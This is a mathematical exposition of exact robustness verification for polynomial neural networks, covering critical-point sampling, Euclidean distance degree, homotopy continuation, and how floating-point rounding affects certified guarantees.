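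The running network is simple enough that we can keep the original coordinates. Let $\sigma_1=-\tfrac25$. For $k=1$, the equations $B=0$ and $\partial B/\partial x_2=0$ give one critical point on each branch of the decision boundary. The horizontal line through either point meets the boundary again about $0.72$ away, so $\lambda=\tfrac14$ is small enough. After rounding, the four sample points are $(-1,0.08)$, $(-0.5,0.08)$, $(-0.3,0.32)$ and $(0.2,0.32)$, where $B$ is about $-1.98$, $0.94$, $0.94$ and $-1.98$. For $k=2$, there are no real solutions, because the line $x_1=-\tfrac25$ doesn't meet the boundary. The last point is $(-\tfrac25,0)$, where $B=1.12$. These five points include at least one from each of the three regions of the plane, whereas the CAD in the previous section used 17 cells.

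### Rational parametrisations and msolve

The coordinates of critical points are usually irrational. The algorithm stores them together as a *rational parametrisation*, which expresses all the coordinates in terms of the roots of one polynomial in a new variable $t$. For the two critical points of the running network, the parametrisation is equivalent to

$$25t^2+20t+1=0,\qquad x_1=t,\qquad x_2=\frac{t+1}{3}.$$

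If $w(t)$ is the polynomial whose roots describe the points, each coordinate has the form $v_i(t)/w'(t)$. Dividing by the derivative $w'$ is optional but helps limit the size of the coefficients. To find the sign of another polynomial at all these points, we substitute these expressions for its variables, which leaves a one-variable problem that we can solve with Sturm sequences.

Berthomieu, Gillot and Safey El Din's implementation uses the library msolve to compute the parametrisations and isolate their real roots. Exact calculations with fractions can produce very large intermediate numbers. To avoid this, msolve solves the system modulo several primes and reconstructs the exact rational coefficients from the results. The calculations for different primes are independent, so they could run in parallel.

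The theoretical version of the algorithm takes $f$ as a *straight-line program*, a list of additions, subtractions and multiplications. A polynomial network already has this form, so it doesn't need to be expanded. If the program for $f$ has $L$ operations, another program with at most $3L$ operations computes $f$ and all its partial derivatives, using the same principle as backpropagation.

### Smoothness and boxes

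An output bound $f\le M$ corresponds to the surface $f=M$. A polynomial takes only finitely many values at its critical points, so this surface is smooth for all but finitely many thresholds $M$. If it isn't smooth, we can try to prove a slightly smaller bound, which would imply the original one. This doesn't help if the maximum of $f$ is exactly $M$. Berthomieu, Gillot and Safey El Din made singular examples smooth in their experiments by subtracting $2^{-32}$. They plan to publish a second algorithm that does not require smoothness.

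The algorithm handles only one polynomial on the whole space, while most properties concern a limited region. Multiplying $f$ by the polynomials that describe the edges of the region doesn't work, because the resulting surface is singular wherever $f=0$ meets an edge, including at complex points. In the test property, the decision boundary meets the edges of the strip only at non-real complex points.

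For a box, we can instead apply the algorithm to each face separately, ignoring the limits on its free coordinates, and keep only the sample points that lie in the face. Suppose $f$ is negative somewhere in the box, and choose a face of the lowest possible dimension that contains a point with $f<0$. Since $f$ is not negative on any smaller face, a piece of the region $f<0$ that meets the chosen face cannot reach its boundary. The piece therefore lies entirely inside the face, and the algorithm finds a point in it. This method requires $f=0$ to be smooth on every face, which also rules out ties. If $f$ were zero somewhere in the box but never negative, it would have a minimum there, and the surface would be singular on the face containing that point.

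### Cost in terms of the Bézout bound

The largest system the algorithm solves is the one for $k=1$, which contains one equation of degree $d$ and $n-1$ equations of degree at most $d-1$. Its Bézout bound is

$$D=d(d-1)^{n-1}.$$

Berthomieu, Gillot and Safey El Din prove that the number of bit operations is essentially cubic in $D$ for finding the parametrisations and essentially quartic in $D$ for finding rational sample points. Both estimates leave out factors that grow only polynomially with $n$, $d$ and the size of the coefficients.

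| Inputs $n$ | $D$ for $d=4$ | $D^3$ | $D^4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 1,728 | 20,736 |
| 5 | 324 | $3.4\times10^7$ | $1.1\times10^{10}$ |
| 8 | 8,748 | $6.7\times10^{11}$ | $5.9\times10^{15}$ |
| 9 | 26,244 | $1.8\times10^{13}$ | $4.7\times10^{17}$ |

For a polynomial of degree 4, each additional input triples $D$, which multiplies the cubic estimate by 27 and the quartic estimate by 81. By comparison, each additional variable roughly squares the CAD bound.

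An older approach to the same problem adds a variable $x_{n+1}$ and looks for points on the surface $x_{n+1}f=1$, which has a point above every input where $f\ne0$. The best bit-complexity bound for this approach grows as $d^{3n+6}$, so for $d=4$ each additional input variable multiplies the bound by 64.

The computation can take less time if $f$ has a low degree in some of its variables. A random change of coordinates would normally obscure this structure because it mixes all the variables. The 2026 algorithm therefore writes the critical-point equations in the original coordinates, using only suitable combinations of the partial derivatives of $f$. It can then replace $D$ with $d$ times the product of the degrees of these partial derivatives, omitting one of the lowest degree.

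In practice, solving the critical-point systems took the most time, even though the theoretical estimate is higher for the rational approximations. That estimate assumes very large numbers, which rarely occur. For random polynomials of degree 4, the implementation solved the eight-variable system, which has 8,748 complex solutions, but did not finish the nine-variable one.

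## The exact distance from an input to the decision boundary

The previous section used the critical points of a coordinate or of a network's output. For robustness, it is better to use those of the distance from the input $\xi$. The smallest value of this distance on the decision boundary is the *robustness radius*, the distance from $\xi$ to the nearest input at which the predicted class can change. Computing this radius once settles robustness for every $\varepsilon$. Alexandr and colleagues develop this approach for polynomial networks and use the number of critical points to measure how hard a network is to verify.

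### Ignoring the other classes

Suppose the network predicts class $c$ at $\xi$. A point where $c$ ties with another class $c'$ is on the decision boundary only if no third class scores higher there. With $k$ classes, the boundary between $c$ and $c'$ is therefore defined by the tie and $k-2$ inequalities, one for each remaining class. Alexandr and colleagues prove that dropping all of these inequalities doesn't change the radius, provided that $c$ alone has the highest score at $\xi$.

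The point $x^*$ nearest to $\xi$ at which $c$ ties with any rival lies on the true boundary, because no class scores higher than $c$ there. If some third class $\ell$ did, $c$ would score higher than $\ell$ at $\xi$ and lower at $x^*$, so the two classes would tie somewhere on the line segment between these points. That tie would be closer to $\xi$ than $x^*$ is, which contradicts the choice of $x^*$.

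The result holds for the minimum over all rival classes but can fail for a single pair. Consider one input variable $x$, three classes with scores $0$, $x-2$ and $2x-2$, and $\xi=0$. The first class ties with the second at $x=2$, but the third scores higher there, so the true boundary between the first two is empty. The radius is 1 whether or not the tie at $x=2$ is counted, because the first class ties with the third at $x=1$.

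Each inequality would have added an equation and an unknown. For eight inputs and ten classes, dropping the inequalities reduces each system from 17 equations to 9, but there are still nine systems to solve, one for each rival class.

### The critical equations

Let $B=f_c-f_{c'}$. Where the boundary is smooth, the shortest segment from $\xi$ meets it at a right angle, so the segment is parallel to the gradient of $B$. The critical equations are

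$$x-\xi=\lambda\nabla B(x),\qquad B(x)=0,$$

where $\lambda$ is an extra unknown. These are $n+1$ polynomial equations in $n+1$ unknowns. We solve them for each rival, discard the solutions that are not real, and take the smallest distance that remains.

This procedure can fail if the boundary has a singular point. Draisma, Horobeţ and colleagues (2013), in *The Euclidean Distance Degree of an Algebraic Variety*, use the cardioid, a heart-shaped curve with a cusp at the origin, as their first example. Its equation is

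$$(x_1^2+x_2^2+x_1)^2=x_1^2+x_2^2,$$

and two squaring layers can produce it as a decision boundary. From the input $(-\tfrac14,0)$, the nearest point of the curve is the cusp, at distance $\tfrac14$. But $\nabla B$ is zero at the cusp, so the cusp does not satisfy the critical equations. Their only real solution is $(-2,0)$, the *farthest* point of the curve, at distance $\tfrac74$. A verifier that relied on these equations alone would report a radius seven times too large. To be safe, it must also solve $B=0$ and $\nabla B=0$ together and include any singular points in the comparison. Almost all choices of weights give a smooth boundary, but weights that someone has rounded or constrained may not.

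### The radius of the running network

Let $\xi=(-\tfrac25,\tfrac15)$ in the running network. This is the centre of the hyperbola, where $B=1$ and both partial derivatives are zero. Writing $y=x-\xi$ therefore removes the linear terms:

$$B=1-8y_1^2-2y_1y_2+3y_2^2.$$

The first critical equation becomes

$$y_1=\lambda(-16y_1-2y_2),\qquad y_2=\lambda(-2y_1+6y_2).$$

Let $t=y_1^2+y_2^2$ be the squared distance. Multiplying the first equation by $y_1$ and the second by $y_2$, and then adding, gives $t=2\lambda(-8y_1^2-2y_1y_2+3y_2^2)$. On the boundary the bracket equals $-1$, so $\lambda=-t/2$. Substituting this back gives

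$$(1-8t)\,y_1=t\,y_2,\qquad (1+3t)\,y_2=t\,y_1.$$

These have a nonzero solution only if $(1-8t)(1+3t)=t^2$, which simplifies to

$$25t^2+5t-1=0.$$

The positive root is $t=(\sqrt5-1)/10\approx0.12361$, so the radius is $\sqrt t\approx0.3516$. Each branch of the hyperbola has one point at this distance, near $(-0.050,0.232)$ and $(-0.750,0.168)$ respectively. The other root, $t\approx-0.324$, comes from two critical points with complex coordinates, for which a squared "distance" can be negative.

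We can test a particular $\varepsilon$ without calculating any square roots. The polynomial $25t^2+5t-1$ increases for positive $t$, so $\varepsilon$ is below the radius exactly when the polynomial is negative at $t=\varepsilon^2$. For $\varepsilon=0.35$ it is about $-0.0123$, and for $\varepsilon=0.352$ it is about $0.0033$. The network is therefore robust within 0.35 of this input but not within 0.352.

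Earlier results confirm that the radius is about right. No boundary point lies in the column between $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which extends $\sqrt3/5\approx0.3464$ on either side of $\xi$, so the radius is at least $\sqrt3/5$. On the horizontal line through $\xi$, $B=1-8y_1^2$, which is zero at $y_1=\sqrt{1/8}\approx0.3536$, so the radius is at most $\sqrt{1/8}$.

### Tracking solutions from an easier system

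The centre is an unusually convenient input, and most inputs and networks need a general solver. Alexandr and colleagues use *homotopy continuation*, a numerical method that starts from a system $G$ with known solutions and gradually deforms it into the system $F$ that we want to solve. In between, it solves

$$\gamma(1-t)\,G+t\,F=0$$

as $t$ goes from 0 to 1. (Here $t$ measures progress, and $\gamma$ is a fixed complex number.) To solve $x^3-4x^2+8x-8=0$, for example, it can start from $x^3=1$. As $t$ increases, the three cube roots of 1 move through the complex plane until they reach $2$ and $1\pm\sqrt3\,i$.

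The computer follows each solution path in small steps, each time moving along the tangent and then correcting the result with Newton's method. This tracking could fail if two paths met, but if $\gamma$ is chosen at random, then with probability one no two paths meet before $t=1$.

The full certification algorithm is as follows.

1. Find the class $c$ that wins at $\xi$.
2. For each rival, write down the critical equations and a start system.
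3. Follow every path to $t=1$ and keep the real endpoints.
4. Take the smallest distance from $\xi$ to any of these endpoints, over all rivals.
5. Certify the input if this distance is greater than $\varepsilon$.

The calculation uses floating-point numbers, so it is debatable whether its certificates count as exact. The main danger is losing a path, because the missing endpoint might have been the nearest one.

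Alexandr and colleagues tested the algorithm in the style of SoundnessBench, on networks with eight inputs and two classes. They trained the networks to misclassify 80 points, each between $0.98\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ from a chosen input, just inside the allowed distance. The algorithm certified none of these 80 inputs. Of 80 other inputs with no planted counterexample, it rejected 34 and certified 46. The test would have exposed a verifier that often missed the nearest point, but it doesn't show that all 46 certificates are correct.

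### The ED degree

The number of real solutions to the critical equations varies with the input $\xi$, but the number of complex solutions is the same for almost every input. Draisma and colleagues named this number the *Euclidean distance degree*, or ED degree. More precisely, it is the number of complex critical points of the squared distance from a generic point, counting only those where the surface is smooth. A point is *generic* if it lies outside a certain exceptional set of zero volume.

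A line or plane has ED degree 1 because there is only one perpendicular to it from a given point. A circle has ED degree 2 because it has one nearest point and one farthest point. The hyperbola in the running example has ED degree 4.

Exceptional inputs usually have fewer critical points, but they can also have infinitely many. For example, if the input is the centre of a circle, every point of the circle is critical. If this happens, we can move $\xi$ slightly and solve the problem there. Moving the input by a distance $\eta$ changes the radius by at most $\eta$, so subtracting $\eta$ from the answer gives a lower bound on the radius at the original input.

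For one squaring or bilinear layer, we can see directly where the ED degree comes from. The boundary has the form $x^\top Ax+b^\top x+c_0=0$ with a symmetric matrix $A$. If we rotate the coordinates to line up with the eigenvectors of $A$, the critical equations separate and give

$$x_i=\frac{\xi_i+\lambda b_i}{1-2\lambda\sigma_i},$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th eigenvalue. Substituting these expressions into the equation of the boundary leaves a single equation in $\lambda$. Clearing its denominators, which are squares, contributes degree 2 for each distinct nonzero eigenvalue. The ED degree is therefore $2n$ if the boundary is smooth and the eigenvalues are all different and nonzero.

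For a single bilinear layer on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the ED degree is small, at most 1,568 for each pair of classes, and finding the distance reduces to solving nine equations in one unknown.

### Formulas for wider and deeper networks

For higher degrees, the count grows much faster. Let $d$ now be the degree of the activation function. Alexandr and colleagues prove that a network with $n$ inputs, one hidden layer of $h$ units and generic weights has a decision boundary of ED degree

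$$d\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}(d-1)^i,\qquad m=\min(n,h).$$

For squaring units this is $2m$, and for cubing units it is $3(2^m-1)$.

The exponent is the smaller of the input dimension and the width. If there are fewer units than inputs, moving perpendicular to all the weight vectors changes no score, so the nearest boundary point lies in the $h$-dimensional slice through $\xi$ that these vectors span. If there are more units than inputs, the extra units don't raise the ED degree, because the distance to the boundary already has as many critical points as it can have for any surface of the same degree. With eight inputs and cubing units, the ED degree is 21 for three hidden units, 189 for six, and 765 for eight or more.

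With $s$ hidden layers the total degree is $D=d^s$. (The previous section used $D$ for a Bézout bound.) If every hidden layer has at least $n$ units, the ED degree is

$$D\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(D-1)^i,$$

which is also the maximum for any surface of degree $D$, by a general bound of Draisma and colleagues. Two squaring layers give $2(3^n-1)$, or 484 for five inputs and 13,120 for eight. The last and largest term of the sum, $D(D-1)^{n-1}$, is the Bézout bound from the previous section. For two squaring layers, finding the nearest point therefore involves only about one and a half times as many solutions as the largest system in the 2026 sampling algorithm.

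The opposite extreme is a first layer of at least $n$ units followed by layers with a single unit each. The later layers then apply a polynomial in one variable to a polynomial $P(x)$ of degree $d$, so the boundary splits into $d^{s-1}$ separate surfaces on which $P$ is constant. The ED degree is $D\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}(d-1)^i$, which for five inputs and two squaring layers is 20 instead of 484.

No general formula is known between these extremes. Alexandr and colleagues computed eight cases, which the table compares with the maximum for the same total degree.

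| Inputs | Hidden widths | Activation degree | Total degree | ED degree | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, 2 | 2 | 4 | 36 | 52 |
| 4 | 4, 3 | 2 | 4 | 128 | 160 |
| 4 | 4, 2 | 2 | 4 | 64 | 160 |
| 5 | 5, 3 | 2 | 4 | 260 | 484 |
| 3 | 3, 2 | 3 | 9 | 333 | 657 |
| 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | 9 | 81 | 657 |
| 3 | 3, 2, 2 | 2 | 8 | 168 | 456 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 2 | 2 | 8 | 328 | 456 |

The position of the narrow layer strongly affects the ED degree. The two cubing networks each have one layer of two units and one of three, but the ED degree is 333 if the narrow layer comes second and 81 if it comes first. Because 81 is the maximum ED degree for a polynomial of degree 9 in two variables, a narrow first layer has the same effect as removing an input.

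These networks can produce only a small part of all polynomials of their degree, and Alexandr and colleagues give this as the reason for the reductions in ED degree. It can't be the whole reason, because a layer of eight cubing units on eight inputs still has the maximum ED degree of 765, though it can produce at most a 73-dimensional family of boundary polynomials out of a 165-dimensional space.

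Singularities at infinity account for the 16 missing critical points in the first row. The boundary is $\alpha_1q_1^2+\alpha_2q_2^2+\beta=0$ for two quadratic polynomials $q_1$ and $q_2$. The leading parts of $q_1$ and $q_2$ are both zero in four complex directions, and the boundary has a singular point at infinity in each. Each of these points reduces the ED degree by four. In the second row, the leading parts of three quadratic polynomials are all zero in eight complex directions, which accounts for the difference of 32.

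### Attention without softmax

The same paper reports ED degrees for *lightning self-attention*, a form of attention that leaves out the softmax. The input is a matrix $X$ with one column of numbers for each token, and the layer computes

$$VX(X^\top AX),$$

where $V$ and $A$ are weight matrices. Every output is a cubic polynomial. A linear layer then turns the outputs into scores for two classes. If $X$ has $N$ entries, a generic cubic boundary would have ED degree $3(2^N-1)$. The next table gives the largest value found for each $N$ over the choices of token length, number of tokens, rank of $A$ and number of rows of $V$.

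| Entries $N$ | Largest ED degree found | Generic cubic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 39 | 45 |
| 6 | 143 | 189 |
| 8 | 479 | 765 |
| 9 | 895 | 1,533 |
| 10 | 1,155 | 3,069 |

Many configurations have values far below these maxima. Ten entries arranged as five tokens of length two give 117 if $A$ has rank 2 and $V$ has two rows. Two tokens of length five give 481 with the same settings, and increasing the rank of $A$ from 2 to 3 raises this to 1,034.

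If $A$ has rank 1 and $V$ has a single row, the ED degree can stop growing as the input gets larger. For a single token, it is 12 whether the token has four numbers or ten, and the boundary depends on only three weighted sums of the inputs. For tokens of length one, the ED degree is 7 for any number of tokens, although the boundary depends on all the inputs. This boundary has the form $\|x\|^2(w\cdot x)=\text{constant}$, which is symmetric under rotation about the direction $w$. The nearest point lies in the plane that contains $\xi$ and this axis, so the problem is two-dimensional.

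These results are numerical. The search starts from one known critical point and finds others by varying the weights and the input around closed loops. It stops when new loops seem to yield no more points, but this rule is heuristic, so some of the true values could be higher. The largest inputs had only ten numbers, while a language model's attention layer handles thousands.

### How many critical points are real

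Only real critical points can be the nearest point, and there are usually far fewer of them. To estimate how many, Alexandr and colleagues consider a network with one hidden layer and random Gaussian weights, in the limit of infinite width. For a fixed number of inputs $n$, they prove that the expected number of real critical points grows no faster than $d^{n/2}$, whereas the number of complex ones grows like $d^n$. For one input, the exact expected number is

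$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{2d-1}},$$

which is about 2.3 for $d=10$, compared with 10 complex critical points.

Homotopy continuation must follow the complex paths too, since it cannot identify in advance which of them will end at real points, so the bound does not imply a square-root saving in verification time. The bound also describes growth with the degree and contains an unspecified constant that depends on $n$ and $\xi$, so it gives little information about the effect of adding inputs to a network of fixed degree. Training might also change the numbers, because trained weights are not random. Even for a fixed curve, the average depends on the distribution of the inputs. Draisma and colleagues point out that for the cardioid, it can be any number between 1 and 3.

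### Inputs where critical points merge

The number of real critical points changes when two of them merge and become a complex pair. The set of inputs at which critical points merge is the *ED discriminant*. For the running network, this set is a curve defined by a polynomial of degree 6 in the two input coordinates. Inputs on one side of the curve have two real critical points, and those on the other side have four.

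The input $(-2,0)$ is on the discriminant curve. Two critical points merge there at $(-\tfrac45,\tfrac25)$, about $1.265$ away, but a closer critical point near $(-0.832,-0.374)$, about $1.226$ away, determines the radius. As the input crosses the discriminant here, the number of real critical points changes, but the radius does not jump and the nearest point stays on the same part of the boundary. The discriminant mainly shows where numerical solving requires care, because near it a solver may not reliably distinguish two close real solutions from a complex pair.

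Calculating the discriminant by elimination is already infeasible for small attention layers. For a layer with ED degree 17, Alexandr and colleagues instead sampled 15,000 inputs on two-dimensional slices of the input space. The number of real critical points was always odd, because the total is 17 and the non-real ones come in pairs. It reached nine in one region.

### Weights that lower the ED degree

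The *parameter discriminant* is the set of weights for which the ED degree is lower than for generic weights. With one squaring layer, Alexandr and colleagues describe it completely. Let $r$ be the number of distinct nonzero eigenvalues of $A$, and let $M$ be the symmetric matrix

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}A&\tfrac12b\\[2pt]\tfrac12b^\top&c_0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The ED degree is $2r+1$ if the rank of $M$ exceeds that of $A$ by two, $2r$ if it exceeds it by one, and $2r-2$ if the ranks are equal. So the ED degree is below $2n$ exactly when $A$ is singular, $M$ is singular, or $A$ has a repeated eigenvalue. With two inputs, the boundary is a conic section.

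| Boundary | Condition | ED degree |
|---|---|---|
| Ellipse (not a circle) or hyperbola | none of the three conditions | 4 |
| Parabola | $A$ singular, $M$ not | 3 |
| Circle | repeated eigenvalue | 2 |
| Two crossing lines | $M$ singular, $A$ not | 2 |

The running network with equal output biases belongs in the last row. $B$ then factors as $(x_2-2x_1-1)(4x_1+3x_2+1)$, and the only critical points are the feet of the perpendiculars from $\xi$ to each line.

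This suggests that networks could be trained to be easier to verify. Alexandr and colleagues add $0.1\,(\det M)^2$ to the training loss of a quadratic network that learns XOR, where the class depends on whether the two inputs have the same sign. The penalty moves the boundary from a hyperbola towards the two axes, $x_1x_2=0$, and they report that the ED degree falls from 4 to 2.

However, the ED degree is 2 only if $\det M$ is exactly zero, and a penalty normally makes it small but not zero. Take the boundary $x_1x_2=\delta$ and the input $(1,1)$. The first coordinates of the critical points satisfy

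$$(x_1^2-\delta)(x_1^2-x_1+\delta)=0.$$

For $\delta=10^{-6}$ there are still four solutions. Two are close to the feet of the perpendiculars, at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. The other two, at $\pm(0.001,0.001)$, are so close together that they may be hard to separate numerically. Training has to enforce the condition exactly to get the benefit, for instance by using the same output bias for both classes in the running network.

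Even then, a singular $M$ only lowers the ED degree from $2n$ to $2n-2$ for a network with $n$ inputs, which removes two of the 1,568 critical points when $n = 784$. Repeated eigenvalues can reduce the ED degree far more, since a sphere has ED degree 2 in any number of dimensions, but they restrict the network much more.

### Do few critical points make verification cheap?

Maxim, Rodriguez and Wang (2019), in *Euclidean distance degree of projective varieties*, call the number of critical points (the ED degree) "a good indicator of the running time" for solving a nearest-point problem exactly. The eight-input experiments only partly support this. With ten hidden units, changing the activation from squaring to cubing raised the ED degree from 16 to 765 and the average time per input from about 0.03 to 4.5 seconds. But cubing networks with six hidden units took longer, 5.4 to 5.8 seconds,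 even though their ED degree is only 189. Among the squaring networks, too, some with a lower ED degree took longer.

The likely reason is that the solver did not use the smaller number. Its start system depends on which monomials appear in the equations, and after expansion these are the same for six units as for ten. It would then follow at least 765 paths in both cases, and for the narrower network at least 576 of them would go off to infinity. Such paths waste time and can make the result less reliable. In their attention experiments, Alexandr and colleagues found that diverging paths caused numerical instability and lost valid solutions, so they used closed loops there instead.

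The ED degree better predicts how much computation each *additional* input takes. Once the solver has found all the critical points for one generic input, it can move that input to any other and follow only the finite solutions. The 15,000 sampled inputs for the attention layer needed 17 paths each. When certifying thousands of inputs to one network, the first solution may be slow, but the computation for each later input is roughly proportional to the ED degree times the number of rival classes.

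In other problems, the number of critical points is a very poor measure of difficulty. Draisma and colleagues show that the nearest-point problem for $s\times s$ matrices of rank at most $r$ has $\binom sr$ critical points. For $s=100$ and $r=50$ there are about $10^{29}$, yet the singular value decomposition, a routine calculation, directly gives the nearest matrix of rank at most 50.

In a ReLU network, by contrast, the decision boundary is flat within each region where the same units are active. It has ED degree 1 there, so each local distance problem is trivial. The difficulty comes from the number of regions, which can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

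## What an exact answer guarantees

Researchers call both CAD and homotopy continuation "exact". Alexandr and colleagues call their robustness algorithm exact because, in theory, homotopy continuation finds every isolated complex solution, but a floating-point implementation doesn't guarantee this. The methods differ most in what could make a finding of no counterexample wrong.

### Four kinds of exact computation

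| Computation | Example | What can make "no counterexample" wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Symbolic, with no random choices | CAD | a programming error, or an input that breaks the method's conditions |
| Symbolic, correct with a chosen probability | the 2026 critical-point algorithm | the same, or an unlucky random choice |
| Numerical, with a proof for each solution found | homotopy continuation followed by an interval test | a solution that the program never found |
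| Numerical, without such proofs | homotopy continuation alone | a missing or inaccurate solution |

Even a symbolic solver can give a wrong answer because of a programming error. Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, reports that the solver z3 sometimes returns "unsatisfiable" for a formula that has a solution.

Berthomieu and colleagues prove that the 2026 critical-point algorithm returns a point in every connected component with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, where the user chooses $\varepsilon$ in advance. Otherwise it may stop with "fail", or it may return an incomplete list without any warning. Choosing a very small $\varepsilon$ adds little computation. For five inputs and degree 4, $\varepsilon=10^{-6}$ requires random matrix entries of up to about $2\times10^{18}$, and $\varepsilon=10^{-12}$ makes these entries only 20 bits longer. Anyone can check a counterexample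 by substituting it into the polynomial, so an undetected error can only be a missed counterexample.

A standard test for a numerical solution applies Newton's method to a small box around it instead of a single point, using interval arithmetic that rounds outwards. If the resulting box lies strictly inside the original one, the original box contains exactly one true solution. This proves that a true solution exists close to the numerical one, but it doesn't show whether there are others outside the box.

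### A region that a numerical solver missed

HypersurfaceRegions is a numerical program that looks for a point in every region where a polynomial is nonzero. Berthomieu and colleagues ran it on

$$f=\left((x_1-1)^2+x_2^2-1-2^{-16}\right)\left((x_1+1)^2+x_2^2-1-2^{-16}\right).$$

This polynomial is zero on two circles, each with a radius slightly larger than 1. They overlap in a thin lens around the origin, about 0.008 tall and 0.000015 wide, where $f$ is positive. The program finished normally but missed the lens. If the lens had been the set of counterexamples to a property, a verifier that relied on this output would have certified a false property.

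HypersurfaceRegions has internal checks, but they did not detect the problem here. In the same experiments, it stopped with an error on five of the 13 examples from applications because it had found critical points too close to singular ones.

The 2026 algorithm doesn't cover this polynomial either, since the circles cross at $(0,\pm2^{-8})$ and the curve $f=0$ is singular there. Subtracting $2^{-32}$, as in the other singular examples, would remove the positive region, because the largest value of $f$ in the lens is exactly $2^{-32}$, at the origin. A CAD finds the lens without any adjustment. It cuts the $x_1$-axis at 0, where the circles cross, and one of the cells above that point is the segment between $x_2=-2^{-8}$ and $x_2=2^{-8}$.

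### Proving that no solution is missing

Comparing a numerical list of solutions with an upper bound on their number can show that the list is complete. For a network with five inputs and two squaring layers, the critical equations for the distance to the decision boundary have at most 484 isolated solutions. If the interval test confirms 484 solutions in separate boxes, there can't be another isolated one. For the network in the running example, confirming four solutions is enough.

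This argument works only if the number of solutions equals the bound. For layers of five and three squaring units, the ED degree is 260, but a complete list would contain only 36 solutions, leaving 224 possible solutions unaccounted for. Someone would first have to prove that 36 is the correct count, which is known only from a computation. The interval test also fails where two solutions merge, as they do for the input $(-2,0)$ in the running network.

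Another way is to divide the whole region into boxes and use interval arithmetic to show that each box contains either no solution or exactly one. This does not require knowing how many solutions there are, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

### How small a positive minimum can be

Numerical methods have trouble distinguishing zero from a very small number. Suppose the test strip began exactly at $\alpha=(-2-\sqrt3)/5$, where its edge touches the decision boundary at $x_2=(\alpha+1)/3$. A floating-point calculation of $B$ at that point might give $10^{-17}$, which could be a tie or a narrow win. To decide exactly, we substitute $x_2=(x_1+1)/3$ into $B$ and get

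$$-\tfrac13\left(25x_1^2+20x_1+1\right).$$

This is a multiple of the polynomial that defines $\alpha$, so $B$ is exactly zero.

In general, a program tests whether a polynomial $q$ is zero at a real algebraic number by computing the greatest common divisor of $q$ and the number's defining polynomial. The value is zero exactly when this divisor has a root in the isolating interval. Otherwise, the program shrinks the interval until the sign of $q$ is clear. The shrinking always ends, but it can take a long time, because polynomials with small coefficients can have extremely small positive values. Consider

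$$f=(2x_1-1)^2+\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}(x_{i+1}-x_i^2)^2+x_n^2,$$

which two squaring layers can compute. It is never zero, since that would require $x_1=\tfrac12$ and $x_n=0$, while each coordinate is the square of the one before. But if $x_1=\tfrac12$ and each later coordinate is the square of the previous one, then $f=2^{-2^n}$. With ten inputs, this is about $6\times10^{-309}$. With eleven, standard double-precision arithmetic rounds it to zero.

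There is still a limit to how small a positive minimum can be. The minimum is a real algebraic number, and a nonzero root of a polynomial with integer coefficients of size at most $K$ has absolute value at least $1/(K+1)$. Gabriela Jeronimo, Daniel Perrucci and Elias Tsigaridas published an explicit bound in 2013. Suppose that $m$ inequalities describe a bounded region in $n\ge2$ variables, and that all the polynomials have integer coefficients of size at most $H$ and degree at most $d$, where $d$ is even. If the minimum is not zero, its absolute value is at least

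$$\left(2^{4-n/2}\,\tilde H\,d^n\right)^{-n2^nd^n},\qquad \tilde H=\max(H,\,2n+2m).$$

For the running network on the part of the test strip where $-1\le x_2\le1$, we can take $d=2$ and $\tilde H=12$. The bound is then $384^{-32}$, or about $2\times10^{-83}$, while the true minimum is $\tfrac14$. A numerical calculation with a proven error below half the bound would therefore determine whether the minimum is zero. This is feasible for two inputs, but the same formula would require about 80 billion digits for the ten-input polynomial above.

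### Allowing a small error by design

In 2012 Sicun Gao, Jeremy Avigad and Edmund Clarke proposed *delta-decision procedures*, which avoid such extreme precision. The user chooses a tolerance $\delta>0$, and the procedure answers either that the constraints have no solution or that they have one after every inequality is relaxed by $\delta$. If only the relaxed constraints have a solution, the procedure may give either answer.

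To verify the running network on the same box, the procedure searches for a point satisfying $B\le0$, a condition it may relax to $B\le\delta$. Since the minimum of $B$ is $\tfrac14$, any $\delta$ below $\tfrac14$ guarantees the answer "no solution", which proves the property. With $\delta=0.3$, the procedure could instead return $(-\tfrac7{10},\tfrac1{10})$, where $B=\tfrac14$. Evaluating $B$ exactly at that point would show that it isn't a counterexample.

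A "no solution" answer from a delta-decision procedure is as strong a guarantee as one from CAD. The procedure's other answer may mean only that the property comes close to failing. Delta-decision procedures also handle exponentials and sigmoids, but they work only on bounded inputs and cannot prove a property that holds with equality, such as when an output reaches its limit without exceeding it.

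### From the polynomial to the running network

All these guarantees apply to a polynomial, but a deployed network rounds its calculations. A verifier can represent the weights exactly, because every finite floating-point number is rational. For instance, a single-precision weight of 0.1 is stored as exactly $13{,}421{,}773/2^{27}$. However, each addition or multiplication during inference may introduce a small rounding error.

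In the standard model of rounding, each operation returns the exact result multiplied by $1+e$ for some $|e|\le u$, where $u=2^{-24}$ in single precision and $2^{-11}$ in half precision. In the running network, every term of a score goes through at most ten such operations. The weighted sum in a hidden unit accounts for three, which count twice because the unit squares the sum. The squaring adds one and the output layer at most three. The error in a score is therefore at most

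$$\frac{10u}{1-10u}$$

times the sum of the absolute values of its terms.

On the box, $|x_1|\le0.7$ and $|x_2|\le1$, so the terms inside the two hidden units add up to at most $0.7+2=2.7$ and $2.1+1+1=4.1$ in absolute value. For the two scores, this gives

$$2(2.7)^2+(4.1)^2+2=33.39,\qquad (2.7)^2+2(4.1)^2+1=41.91.$$

In single precision, the combined error of the scores is at most $75.3\times6.0\times10^{-7}$, or about $0.000045$, and underflow adds far too little to matter. Class $c$ wins by at least $0.25$ in exact arithmetic, so it also wins in the running program. In half precision the combined bound is about $0.37$, which exceeds the margin, so this calculation no longer proves that $c$ wins in the program. A sharper bound that varies with the input might still prove it.

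The infinite strip shows that the gap can matter. The test property is true for every $x_2$, but at $x_2=10^{20}$ both scores overflow to infinity in single precision, and the program reports a tie. Rounding can also hide deliberate misbehaviour. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks whose output depends on the order or precision of the floating-point operations, and with them could mislead every verifier they tested.

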